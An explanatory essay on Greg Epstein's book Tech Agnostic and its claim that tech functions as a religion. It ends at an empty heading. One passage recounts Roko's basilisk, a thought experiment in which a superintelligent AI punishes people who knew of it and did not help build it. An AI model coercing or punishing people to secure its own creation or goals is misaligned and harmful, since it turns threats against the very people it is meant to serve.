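# Greg Epstein's Tech Agnostic (MIT Press, 2024) and its argument that technology works as a religion

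## The author, the book and earlier writers on technology as religion

*Tech Agnostic: How Technology Became the World's Most Powerful Religion* (2024) is a book by Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who serves atheists, agnostics and other nonreligious people. Epstein argues that "tech", his word for the culture, companies and beliefs of Silicon Valley since the 1980s, now does for billions of people much of what religions used to do. It gives them a community, daily rituals, a paradise to hope for and a hell to fear. He recommends tech agnosticism, which means withholding faith in tech's promises until there is evidence for them. In the rest of the book's long subtitle he calls for a reformation, by which he means changing tech from within, as reformers have changed religions, rather than abolishing it.

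### A chaplain for the nonreligious

Epstein grew up in Queens, New York, in a culturally Jewish but nonreligious family, and majored in religion at the University of Michigan. He spent a summer in Taiwan studying Chan (Zen) Buddhism. According to Ross's profile in Michigan's alumni magazine, *What It Means To Be Human*, he went there looking for something beyond the human and concluded that every religion is a human creation. After a year on tour with a rock band, he discovered humanistic Judaism, a movement that joins Jewish culture to a nonreligious ethics, and began training as one of its rabbis. He was ordained in 2005, according to Harvard Chaplains' *Greg Epstein*, and holds a master's degree from Harvard Divinity School.

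Tom Ferrick, Harvard's first humanist chaplain, hired Epstein as an assistant in 2004. Epstein took over after Ferrick retired the following year, and in 2018 he also became MIT's first humanist chaplain. In *MIT welcomes its first-ever humanist chaplain* (2018), an article in the student newspaper The Tech, he described humanism as a secular way of living an ethical and meaningful life, and summed it up with the title of his first book, "good without God."

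That book, *Good Without God: What a Billion Nonreligious People Do Believe* (2009), was a New York Times bestseller. Ledewitz (2026), in *What do "heathens" believe?*, treats it as a response to the New Atheists, the writers who attacked religion in the 2000s, and notes that Epstein presented a positive humanism without hostility to traditional faith. Ledewitz also points out that, despite the subtitle, Epstein was recommending a philosophy to nonreligious people and had not studied what they actually believe.

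Epstein had argued for years, against New Atheists such as Richard Dawkins and Sam Harris, that religion is far more than belief in a supernatural being, and that for many devout people dogma is an afterthought. He defines religion by the institutions, rituals and values through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. This matters for *Tech Agnostic* because someone who thinks of religion mainly as belief in God will find little of it in technology, while Epstein's definition at least leaves open whether technology works as a religion.

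### From the Humanist Hub to the book

Epstein's *Good Without God* ends with an appeal to readers to start humanist communities. In December 2013 he started one himself, the Humanist Hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a congregation for "atheists, agnostics, and allies". It organized meditation and book groups, family activities and interfaith service projects. Ross reports hundreds of weekly attendees and, at the peak, 11 staff. According to Epstein's MIT profile page, *Greg Epstein*, the Hub held more than 1,000 meetings over five years. Thousands of donors gave millions of dollars, and Epstein worked many 80-hour weeks. He thought secular activists complained too much about the flaws of religion and too rarely asked what should replace it.

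In 2018 Epstein and his colleagues shut the Hub down. He told Ross that the congregational model takes an enormous amount of human labor, which many traditional religions are also struggling with. According to the MIT profile, the decisive consideration was his conclusion that many of the secular young people he hoped to serve already belonged to a kind of congregation, technology. The labor problem would exist without modern technology, so the closure is weak evidence that tech drove the Hub out. But it explains why the idea came to someone in Epstein's position. In *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?*, an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, Epstein recalls that he had imagined congregations as a way to help people build community and "bring the world closer together", a phrase Mark Zuckerberg made part of Facebook's mission statement in 2017.

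According to Ross, the idea for the book came to Epstein one day in a café, when it struck him that social media had overtaken religious and secular congregations as a source of human connection. He began listing other ways in which Silicon Valley resembles a religion and could not finish the list. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), he said his teachers had taught him to see religion as the most powerful "social technology" ever created, but he came to think that this was probably no longer true, because tech had taken its place. He uses "social technology" loosely and in the book also applies it to midwifery, so it seems to cover any human invention that works by organizing people.

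The MIT appointment led to a residency at TechCrunch, a news site that covers Silicon Valley. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research center on the internet and society, lists Epstein as the site's first "ethicist in residence", in 2019–20. Over 18 months he published nearly 40 long pieces on TechCrunch about the ethics of technologies and the companies behind them. In the summer of 2019, he attended an MIT conference on the future of work. On the way home, the subway's fare card reader displayed "Not Enough Value", and for a split second he took the message as a judgment on himself. He tells this story in the introduction to lead into his psychological explanation of tech belief. He thinks much of this belief comes from a fear of having no worth beyond one's achievements. He knew that fear from his father, who measured himself by what he could earn and died thinking he had failed.

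Epstein conducted nearly two hundred interviews for the book, with venture capitalists, gig workers, engineers, clergy, labor activists, psychotherapists and historians. He wrote most of it between 2021 and 2023. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse*, that he wanted almost every chapter to follow the life and struggles of a particular person, and that he could probably have finished two or three years sooner if he had cared less about storytelling. Ledewitz's remark about Epstein's first book applies to some extent here. Interviews with people Epstein sought out can show in detail how some technologists and their critics talk and think, but not how many of tech's billions of users feel anything like devotion.

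### The plan of the book

MIT Press published *Tech Agnostic* on October 29, 2024. The hardback has 368 pages. The introduction opens in the year 312, when the Roman emperor Constantine adopted the Christian God in the hope of winning a battle. Epstein compares the rise of tech to the mass conversion that followed. Eight chapters in three parts follow the introduction.

Part I, "Beliefs", has two chapters, "Tech Theology" and "Doctrine". Epstein uses "theology" for the large story a religion tells about the world and "doctrine" for a specific belief within that story, such as heaven or hell. In the theology chapter, he answers people who told him, often as a complaint, that the real religion is capitalism. He also covers Way of the Future, an AI-worshipping church that the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US government. The doctrines Epstein finds in tech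 include heaven, hell, an afterlife and, less obviously, colonialism.

The second part is "Practices", which Epstein considers more important than beliefs in any religion. Its chapters are "Hierarchies and Castes, or, Utopia for White Men", on power and privilege in tech; "Ritual", on the hundreds of small daily acts of attention to a phone; and "Apocalypse(s)", for which he went to Detroit to look at the city's surveillance cameras. He says he left out the practices that plainly do people good, such as making medicines, safe travel and entertainment, because nobody disputes them. This is a large omission in a book that assesses tech as a whole, and readers have to weigh those benefits for themselves.

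Part III is titled "Beloved Community, or, the Reformation". Its chapter "Apostates and Heretics" is about people who are not quite enemies or allies of technology. "Humanists" is about those who don't believe in tech's message but feel that they share tech's fate. Epstein borrows the idea from his rabbinical training, where his teachers held that someone who says "we" when talking about Jewish history is probably a Jew, whatever they believe. "The Congregation" tells the story of a technological congregation he came across in his research, and the conclusion is titled "Tech Agnosticism Is a Humanism".

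### Earlier writers on technology as religion

Epstein does not present the comparison as his own discovery. He notes that Karl Marx, Martin Heidegger and Martin Luther King Jr. all commented on the relation between technology and religion, and he describes a first wave of books and papers on it in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

The best known of these writers is the media critic Neil Postman, who argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that Americans had largely replaced religion with faith in technology. In Epstein's summary, the change began in the eighteenth century, when Western societies started to turn away from the belief that gods and churches held the answers to questions of meaning, purpose and ethics. People looked instead to science and engineering, at first to solve particular problems, such as how to cross the Atlantic, and then to solve the problem of being human. Postman called a culture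 that takes its goals and its authority from technology a "technopoly", and he thought the United States was the first. He also stated the most obvious difficulty for the comparison with religion: "Technologies work." Planes fly and penicillin kills bacteria, whether or not anyone has faith in them. Epstein accepts this, but he objects when the makers of a useful tool offer it as salvation.

Historian David Nye's *American Technological Sublime* (1994) is a history of the awe, mixed with terror, that Americans have felt before bridges, skyscrapers, the atomic bomb and the Apollo rockets. Nye placed this feeling in a line of "sublime" experience that writers have discussed since ancient Rome and that Immanuel Kant theorized about. His final chapter is on Las Vegas, which developers built to surround visitors with commercial spectacle, and Epstein adds that the phone in a person's pocket now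 does the same. But in explaining Nye, Epstein also concedes that religion was never the only source of such experiences, since people have always felt awe at canyons and starry skies. If so, awe at a machine doesn't make the machine a religion, and Nye's history gives Epstein less support than Postman's argument does.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble, another historian, traced the drive for technological progress back to antiquity. He argued that it came from the same impulse that leads people to seek spiritual perfection, or a heaven. This account conflicts with Postman's view that technology pushed religion aside. Noble hoped his readers would give up the "other-worldly dreams" behind technology and turn their abilities to humane ends on Earth. Epstein comments that, if anything, the opposite happened.

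The most direct evidence in this group comes from the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who observed researchers in person. Beginning in late 1993, as a doctoral student at Stanford, he did fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico among researchers in "artificial life", who were trying to create life inside computers. Nearly all of them were atheists or otherwise nonreligious. Many nonetheless thought of themselves as gods of their simulated worlds, and some believed that what they had made was really alive. One told Helmreich, "Science plays the role of religion in my life." This is only one person's remark, and it concerns science, where he looked for answers to ultimate questions, rather than computers or the companies that sell them. Epstein learned of the study in 2021 while auditing Helmreich's course at MIT. He thought artificial life had led nowhere until generative AI arrived.

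Theologians took up the subject in the same years. Harvey Cox, a professor at Harvard Divinity School, and Anne Foerst, then a postdoctoral researcher there and at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published "Religion and Technology: A New Phase" in 1997. They examined a prediction by Marvin Minsky, the laboratory's founder, that humanity would soon create a computerized form of life as far above people as people are above lifeless chemistry. Cox and Foerst classed this as eschatology, the branch of theology that deals with the final destiny of humanity and the world. They also described the hope for a "cybernetic global village" in which misunderstanding would disappear once billions of people could talk from home, several years before social media companies began to promise much the same. When Epstein interviewed Foerst in 2022, she did not dispute that tech is a religion, but she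 called it "not a particularly satisfying" one.

### Tech as distinct from technology

Epstein claims that his argument is new because it is about tech, whereas Postman, Nye and Noble wrote about technology, a concept that goes back to the Greek *techne*, a way of doing things, and includes stone tools, aspirin and the bicycle. He points out that English speakers rarely used the word "tech" before the 1980s, when the personal computer arrived and the word's frequency in books rose steeply, and that, unlike "technology", it has no plural. In Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*, he dates the tech religion to the late 1980s and the 1990s, when people began to see technological tools as something like gods. He calls tech a splinter group from the older religion of technology that went on to conquer the world.

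A chart of word frequency shows when a word became common, which may not be when a religion began. The ideas that Epstein groups under the name "tech" are a better reason to distinguish it from older technology. They are that digital communication can connect every human being, that every fact and experience can become knowable, that everyone should be watched at all times, and that machines may become intelligent enough to surpass people and become new gods. Nobody would attribute these ideas to the builders of aqueducts. Epstein treats AI as interchangeable with tech for most purposes because AI companies make the same kinds of claims, often more openly.

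Narrowing the subject makes the thesis easier to defend, because Epstein doesn't have to show that plows and vaccines belong to a faith. But he doesn't always keep to the narrower subject. The subtitle uses "Technology", though his argument is about "tech". In the introduction he answers the objection about capitalism by saying that technology is older than capitalism, and gives aqueducts and spears as examples. That is true of technology, but tech, by his own dating, is a few decades old and grew up inside a capitalist economy, so his reply doesn't answer the objection. In interviews he gives a better reply, that tech has absorbed capitalism and left no form of it that isn't technological.

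Many of the beliefs that Epstein counts as tech doctrine come from movements and writers that use their own terms. He criticizes most of them, so neutral definitions are useful. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it works on risks from AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, expects it to end ageing and death.

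## How the book argues that tech works as a religion

Whether tech is a religion depends on what counts as one. Epstein's working definition, given in the introduction, covers the institutions, rituals, values, cultures, identities and beliefs that bind people together and give them meaning. Belief is only one item on this list, and the list doesn't include gods. To be fair to believers, Epstein adds a definition from John Haught, a Catholic theologian, who describes religions as the main ways people have sought reassurance in the face of fate, death and the shame of never living up to what others expect. Haught says they seek it in another dimension of reality that is infinite and inexhaustibly mysterious. Epstein replies by asking what the internet is, if not something that can carry people off into a seemingly infinite dimension. This reply is mostly a play on the word "infinite", because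 Haught means a reality beyond the ordinary world, and the internet, however large, is part of the ordinary world.

Epstein also uses the word "religion" in its Western, Christian-centered sense. He thinks Christians shaped the concept and applied it to other traditions in a way that made Christianity look like the norm. Hinduism and Buddhism, for example, did not begin as "religions". He keeps the Christian sense because he wants readers to see how much power Christianity gained by becoming the model for everything similar. He is open about this choice, but it affects what he finds. The features he looks for in tech, such as doctrine, heaven, hell, heretics and a reformation, are largely those of Christianity. Silicon Valley also grew up in a country full of Christian language, so its leaders may talk about salvation because they are used to that language, even if they don't worship technology.

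In the introduction, Epstein asks whether he means all this literally or has written an elaborate and annoying metaphor, and answers "Yes." He told Hendrix that he meant both. Tech isn't a religion in the way Levandowski's AI church is, but Epstein invites people to "take this ride" and see whether looking at tech as a religion helps them understand it better.

The joke can be read as a literal claim or as a metaphor, and the two need very different support. If Epstein means it literally, he needs a definition of religion that tech meets and other things don't. He also has to defend the ranking in his subtitle, since tech can only be the world's most powerful religion if it is the same kind of thing as Christianity or Islam. A metaphor only has to help people notice something, and nobody can refute it by listing differences between tech and religion. Epstein states his large claims literally,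 such as that tech is the dominant religion of our time. In conversation he is less definite, and in the Center for Humane Technology interview he called the idea "my comparison, my metaphor or whatever".

Epstein's most practical point is a good reason to look harder at tech, even if tech only resembles a religion. He told Hendrix that if a strange new religion of the traditional kind had come to influence a billion people within a generation, everyone would know to be critical of it. But people treat tech as normal because they associate it with science and reason.

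### Constantine's choice

The book's opening story shows why Epstein cares more about a faith's power than its truth. In 312, Constantine was about to fight his co-emperor and brother-in-law, Maxentius. According to the historian Eusebius, whom Epstein follows, Constantine reflected that earlier emperors had trusted many gods and come to bad ends, so he looked for a god who could give him stronger help than his army. His soldiers painted a Christian symbol on their shields. Maxentius led his larger force over a bridge across the Tiber too soon and drowned. Epstein tells the story in business terms, saying the old gods had offered "disappointing returns" and the new one had a better "value proposition".

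Epstein thinks that without Constantine, Christianity might have remained a minor cult with perhaps ten to twenty million followers. He told Publishers Weekly that Constantine chose the Christian God for his "operational power", and that tech is the religion with such power today.

The story gives Epstein a partial answer to Postman's point that technologies work whether or not anyone believes in them. Constantine also wanted something that worked, but in Epstein's telling Maxentius lost through a tactical mistake, so Constantine had to take the god's help on faith. Someone who buys a phone can check whether it makes calls, but an investor who pays now for what AI may do in twenty years has to rely much more on faith, as Constantine did.

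### Theology, commandments, hierarchy and ritual

Epstein told the Center for Humane Technology that something needs a theology to count as a religion. He says the chief symbols of tech's theology are the hockey-stick graph and the invisible hand. The graph is a line that runs flat and then shoots upward, as founders hope their profits and user numbers will. The invisible hand is Adam Smith's image for a market in which people who pursue their own gain end up serving others. Epstein compares these symbols to the crucifix, the Star of David and the Buddhist wheel of Dharma. He also sees a resemblance to the prosperity gospel, which teaches that God wants believers to be rich and that they can become so by giving money to the preacher.

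Aza Raskin, one of the two interviewers, liked the graph as a symbol and said the creed behind it was "that which goes viral is good". Daniel Barcay, the other, gave talks at his old university every year, and he recalled that around 2011 or 2012 the students' science-fiction hopes gave way to a business ideology of giving people whatever they want. These are insiders' impressions, but they support Epstein's view that growth became a value in itself. They are about people who build technology, though, and most people who use a phone have no feelings about a growth chart.

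Epstein argues that tech has moral commands, with "optimization as a commandment and inefficiency as a sin". The introduction follows a user through a day of smart mattresses, toothbrushes and thermostats, and Epstein concludes that the user is the product that must be optimized. He also cites company mottos, such as Google's "don't be evil", and a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen uses the words "we believe" 113 times. Optimization is a better example than the mottos, which most large companies have, because people apply it beyond engineering, where it makes sense, to sleep and friendship, where it often doesn't. Still, many secular moral codes tell people how to live, so such a commandment shows that tech has an ethic but is only weak evidence that tech is a religion.

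Gralla's *Book Review*, in the online magazine The Arts Fuse, repeats three figures from Epstein's chapter on hierarchy: more than 83% of tech executives are white, 80% are men, and white men hold 93% of venture capital dollars, the money that investors put into young companies. The first two match *Diversity in High Tech* (2016), a report by the EEOC, the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. Its data are from 2014 and cover a nationwide sector with 5 to 6 percent of all American workers. At 75 leading Silicon Valley firms, the same report found that 57% of executives were white, 36% were Asian American, and fewer than 1% were Black, so the national figures make Silicon Valley look whiter at the top than it was. Epstein could have supported his argument about hierarchy better with the report's comparison of job levels at those firms, where white employees held 41%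 of professional jobs and 57% of management jobs, while Asian Americans held 50% and 36%.

The venture capital figure is harder to trace. The Juice, an anonymous web page, also gives 93%. CTech's *When technology becomes religion*, an interview with Epstein on an Israeli business site, gives 96%. NYCEDC's *Diversity in Venture Capital* (2023), from New York City's economic development agency, gives more than 98%. Counts of people give much lower figures. The investor Richard Kerby analyzed roughly 1,500 venture capitalists and found that nearly 60% were white men, according to Quartz's *Venture capital's diversity problem in two words*. A survey by The Information found that white men held 53% of the decision-making roles at top US firms, down from nearly 64% in 2018.

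A group's share of venture money can differ a lot from its share of investors if the biggest funds are the least diverse. Axios' *Taking stock of Black venture capital dollars* (2023) reports that Black investors managed about 1% of the $1.42 trillion in US venture assets in 2020. White men clearly dominate venture capital, but the exact 93% figure is unreliable. CTech also says that 40% of tech entrepreneurs went to Harvard or Stanford, but Kerby found that share among investors, so someone probably confused the two groups.

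None of this is specifically religious. According to Gralla, Epstein holds that tech's hierarchies arose for much the same reason as religion's, to make life easier for some by making it harder for others. That is true of most hierarchies, including armies and banks. When CTech's interviewer asked whether this was about power rather than technology, Epstein answered "That's true" and went on to discuss the unprecedented wealth of people like Elon Musk. He makes a better argument in the same interview about how people justify their rank. Religions have often presented power as God's will. In Epstein's account, tech's "chosen ones" owe their position to a "genius" that is nearly always attributed to white men. If people at the top think this way, the resemblance to religion is real, but we can't tell whether they do by counting executives.

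The last part, ritual, involves everyone else. Epstein compares looking at a phone on waking with the morning prayers of Orthodox Jews, and checking it throughout the day with the five daily prayers of Islam. He told CTech that phones remind him of the Torah scroll, which Jews dress in cloth and jewelry and carry in procession although it is not supposed to be an idol. He puts the average number of these small acts of worship at 150 or more a day in *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, and at "a couple hundred" elsewhere.

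In the introduction, Epstein reports opening his phone 532 times in a week. That comes to 76 times a day, about half the average he gives, though he calls himself a "power user". That week he also sent his wife 73 text messages, most while they were under the same roof, and sent 48 messages to his best friend, whose voice he had not heard for nearly six months. He seems bothered that the phone has taken the place of company, which a count of daily checks would not show.

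### Fear of death and fear of worthlessness

Epstein gives two psychological explanations of why people would build such a religion. The first comes from Ernest Becker, who saw the "denial of death" as one of the main human motives. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an excerpt adapted from the book, Epstein argues that life is short and depends on countless things nobody controls, so people imagine vast forces that follow human logic and take an interest in human thoughts. Nonreligious people want this comfort too. He writes that money, power and convenience are not ennobling goals, so some people prefer an enormous story.

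Everyone fears death, however, and people have also tried to outlive themselves through children, nations and works of art. Becker's idea alone can't explain why tech took on this role, or why it did so in the last forty years. Epstein's best answer would be a point he mentions only in passing, that technology has lengthened lives. That makes it easier to believe the people who build it when they promise to end death.

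The second explanation comes from the psychotherapist Alice Miller's *The Drama of the Gifted Child*. Miller thought that even loving parents can teach a child that only outstanding people deserve love, by constantly praising the child for being smart or for winning. The child becomes an adult who has to outwork and outearn everyone. Epstein speaks of "the drama of the gifted technologist", who can't be content with having made an impressive chatbot and has to present it as the solution to everything. Barcay pointed out that Miller treated grandiosity and depression as two sides of one condition, and Epstein agreed that this fits tech. In *The Silicon Valley Religion* (Rushkoff, 2024), Epstein asks listeners to look at tech's most successful leaders and judge whether they seem fulfilled. He also recalls that when he told about twenty Harvard graduate students that they had worth simply for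 existing, as a baby does, one of them said she found the idea laughable.

As a chaplain at Harvard and MIT, Epstein meets an unusual number of people like that student. Miller's theory is plausible for them, and perhaps for some founders, but it doesn't explain much about someone who checks a phone for the bus times. An unhappy motive also doesn't make a belief false, since an insecure engineer can still be right about what a machine will do.

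### Capitalism, sport and compulsion

Epstein's better reply to the objection that capitalism is the real religion is that tech is a sect that has absorbed capitalism entirely. In The Ink's *Tech is a religion. It needs a reformation* (2024), he conceded, "Yes, we're just looking at capitalism," but said tech had taken it over much as a small Mediterranean cult took over the Roman Empire.

Epstein bases his claim that tech has taken over capitalism partly on an exchange with Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. Furman told him that economic statistics on tech companies miss all the technology that General Motors, J. P. Morgan and the corner store use. But Furman said only that tech's takeover of nearly every aspect of life "seems true". General Motors and the corner store also use electricity and bookkeeping, so their use of technology doesn't show that tech has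 taken over capitalism. One could equally say that capitalism took over computing, and cite the invisible hand and the hockey-stick graph as evidence. Epstein's reply holds only for beliefs that capitalism did not already have. These include the promises of an end to death and a god made of software, since factory owners promised customers cheaper goods instead.

Other people told Epstein that sport, work, veganism or the Grateful Dead would pass the same test. He answers that these are small. A football team matters to few people or to a small part of their lives, while tech has billions of users who are on its products almost every minute. MIT News quotes a Boston Globe article in which sports, CrossFit and the American workplace are "at best middling cults" by comparison. Epstein's reply is fair for football but poor for work, which takes up much of the day for billions of people. He also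 agrees with the journalist Derek Thompson that work has become a religious pursuit for many. And an answer about size concedes that a football team may be a religion, though a lesser one, so his definition admits almost anything that people care about together.

Epstein falls back on the claim that no concept fits tech better than religion. He rejects "industry", arguing that every industry is now a tech industry. But "infrastructure" would describe something that everyone depends on and nobody can easily leave, and it doesn't require worship.

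In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Barcay objected that prayer puts people in a contemplative state, whereas his phone pulls him into clicking. Epstein replied that both are ways to dissociate. He said modern stress sets off a bodily response that evolved for fighting or fleeing from a bear, but people can't punch or outrun their problems, so they escape into prayer or endless scrolling through bad news. Raskin countered that phone use is a compulsion, though he granted that people can perform religious rituals compulsively too. Epstein answered that talk of tech gods, and of futures that resemble heaven and hell, can't be an accident. That may be so, but it concerns what some technologists believe and doesn't explain how people use their phones.

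Raskin has the stronger argument. Sleep and alcohol also offer escape, but that doesn't make them rituals. In the introduction, Epstein describes ancient rituals as reminders of the meaning of people's lives, and most people don't get that from checking their messages. He also told CTech that changing one's relationship with technology is like treating an eating disorder, since nobody can give up food. This is a good comparison, and it implies that heavy phone use is like a compulsion.

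### What a religion does and what it believes

Raskin did offer Epstein a way to defend the comparison. He said that people who scroll through a feed let something outside themselves decide how they understand the world, which is one of the things religion does. He called this a "functionalist" definition. A functional definition identifies religions by what they do for people, such as giving them community, comfort and meaning. What scholars call a substantive definition instead identifies them by what they are about, usually gods or some other reality beyond the ordinary one. Epstein's working definition is mainly functional, while Haught's combines the two, with reassurance as the function and another dimension of reality as the substance.

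Tech fits a functional definition of religion best, since it clearly organizes people's days, connects them and gives some of them hope. But work and sport fit that definition too. Epstein's own criticism of tech also weakens the case. He asks why his students and other young adults are so unhappy, and why people with so many devices feel no better. If tech binds people together badly and leaves them without meaning, it does poorly the things that are supposed to make it a religion. Epstein could reply that plenty of churches fail their members and are still churches. But people recognize a failing church as a church by its creed and its god, and a purely functional definition leaves out both.

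Under a substantive definition, Epstein's case is strong for the people in tech who expect a superhuman machine intelligence and speak of it as a god, but they are a small part of the billions he counts as tech's followers. The clearest example is Levandowski's church. Epstein reports that, by Levandowski's own estimate, "a couple thousand people" were joining when he revived it in 2023.

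## What the book says about AI salvation, AI doom, effective altruism and longtermism

### AI gods

Levandowski told the US tax authorities that members of his church, Way of the Future, would accept and worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2017 he told *Wired* that he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god who makes lightning, and asked what else anyone would call it. Epstein recounts that in 2020 a court sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google, and that Donald Trump pardoned him before he had served any of it. In February 2021 Levandowski closed the church and gave its remaining funds, about $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. He announced its revival in November 2023. Since he could close and reopen the church this way, it probably has few members. Epstein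 told Hendrix that he finds Levandowski "sort of ridiculous" but wishes he were a more isolated case.

Epstein considers Roko's basilisk larger and more influential. A user called Roko posted this thought experiment on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. The premise is that a superintelligent AI will one day exist and want to do as much good as possible. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it would want people in the past to have helped bring it about. It might therefore punish those who knew it could exist and did nothing to help, because the prospect of punishment would motivate people now. Epstein calls this "AI hell" and says it comes with a need to convert every nonbeliever.

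Epstein dates Roko's post to 2011, but Roko published it in July 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted it and banned the topic, and Epstein quotes him as saying that the discussion had done some readers "actual psychological damage". But in a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought the argument was correct. He said he was angry that someone who believed he had found an idea that harms whoever reads it would publish it.

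The ban fits poorly with the comparison to hell. Churches that believe in hell warn everyone about it, but the basilisk threatens only people who have heard of it, so anyone who took it seriously would try to keep it quiet. Epstein also gives no estimate of how many people believe in the basilisk, which could be famous even if no one believed in it.

Epstein expects readers to object that such people are half joking, and he answers with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a leading thinker in Mormon transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Cannon said of the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, "In my mind they're the same thing." He runs a company that sells health supplements. When he and Epstein spoke, Cannon was 48, the age at which his father died of cancer. Epstein, who also lost his father to cancer, sympathized.

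Cannon is clearly sincere, but he made room for technology in a religion he already had. His example shows that the two are compatible, which is a weaker claim than Epstein's that technology is itself a religion. To support that claim, Epstein needs nonreligious people who expect the same things Cannon does. Cannon pointed to one when he politely distinguished himself from Ray Kurzweil: "Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist . . . yet." Epstein's favorite teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, used to make nearly the same remark as a joke.

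### Heaven

Kurzweil expects people to upload themselves to the cloud, which would more or less end death, and he takes about 200 pills a day in the hope of living until then. He also says that life will then become meaningful. When Epstein asked whether it hadn't been meaningful already, Kurzweil conceded after some thought that it had been, somewhat. Epstein complained to Hendrix that the predicted change is always just far enough away that nobody can check the prediction. This is a little unfair, because Kurzweil has long given dates that people will be able to check, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

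Epstein also repeats a story from Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who believed one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Lemoine told him that Kurzweil had designed Gemini, Google's main AI system, to resurrect Kurzweil's dead father. Kurzweil has talked for years about using his father's writings to recreate him. But Google fired Lemoine in 2022, before it announced Gemini, so he is not a reliable source on Gemini's purpose.

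Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a material idea of heaven. He tweeted in 2022 that "abundance is our birthright", and Epstein hears an echo of the biblical "be fruitful and multiply", though one word is weak evidence of a religious belief. Epstein's question about who gets the abundance is stronger. Altman was seeking five to seven trillion dollars for data centers, and Epstein says the abundance has so far gone mostly to the "high priests". Epstein agrees with people like the psychologist Steven Pinker that technology has made life better, and says he wouldn't fully want to return to any earlier period. But he adds that past improvement is a poor guide to what comes next, just as the climb in the first minute of a roller coaster ride is a poor guide to the next twenty seconds.

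The largest heaven Epstein describes comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk". Epstein told Publishers Weekly that, according to Bostrom, trillions of digital beings will exist in the future, but only if people immediately do everything possible to create them, and that if people fail, "we are essentially murdering them."

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from an enormous number of digital lives. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by the whole output of one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Together the stars could then run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling those stars would prevent 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If the settlers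 were instead biological humans, with ten billion around each star, delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, although he grants that the argument so far seems to favor the greatest possible hurry. If humanity's future in space lasted one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of it, and cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would gain just as much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the real future could be longer, which makes one point of safety worth a delay of more than ten million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last only years or decades.

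He never speaks of murder, and the word would not fit his argument, because the digital people in his calculation never come to exist. He counts their absence as a lost good. Longtermists have mostly followed him in putting survival first. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use the phrase to mean what is lost by never expanding into space, or by doing it badly, rather than by doing it late.

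It is Marc Andreessen who talks about murder. In the passage of his manifesto that Epstein read to the Center for Humane Technology, he says that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He means people who would otherwise die of preventable causes, not digital beings in other galaxies. Epstein seems to have combined Bostrom's numbers with Andreessen's accusation, but the two men give opposite advice. Bostrom's argument would justify a very long delay for a small gain in safety, while Andreessen objects to any delay.

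Bostrom has since argued for speed, but on different grounds. He had already noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, has a reason to hurry, because people alive today will otherwise die of old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this idea and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the fuller abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he often favors moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

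Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has left out the impersonal point of view, from which the aim is to minimize existential risk. Replying to a critic under the LessWrong post of the same name, he apparently adds that he would not defend the paper's stance as the correct one overall, though the reply's authorship is not certain. None of this supports Epstein's reading, because the new paper came out more than a year after his book and its argument for speed is about people alive today.

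Epstein would have had a better objection if he had read *Astronomical Waste* correctly. Bostrom says in the abstract that standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on making sure that humanity eventually settles space. If so, poverty and racism can hardly ever come first, however bad they are, because so many future lives are at stake. Aza Raskin told Epstein something similar about heaven, that an infinite future good can justify any amount of harm on the way. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Crary (2026) correctly reads Bostrom as putting risk reduction first, but still argues that longtermism gives AI companies an excuse to overlook the harm they do now. Her objection works well against the view that the far future outweighs everything else, but less well against the view that it is one important priority among several.

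Other critics have found religious patterns in the same ideas. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traced Kurzweil's and others' hopes for life without bodies to Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In an interview with Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres compares the transhumanist dislike of the body to Christianity's.

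### Hell and the 10 percent figure

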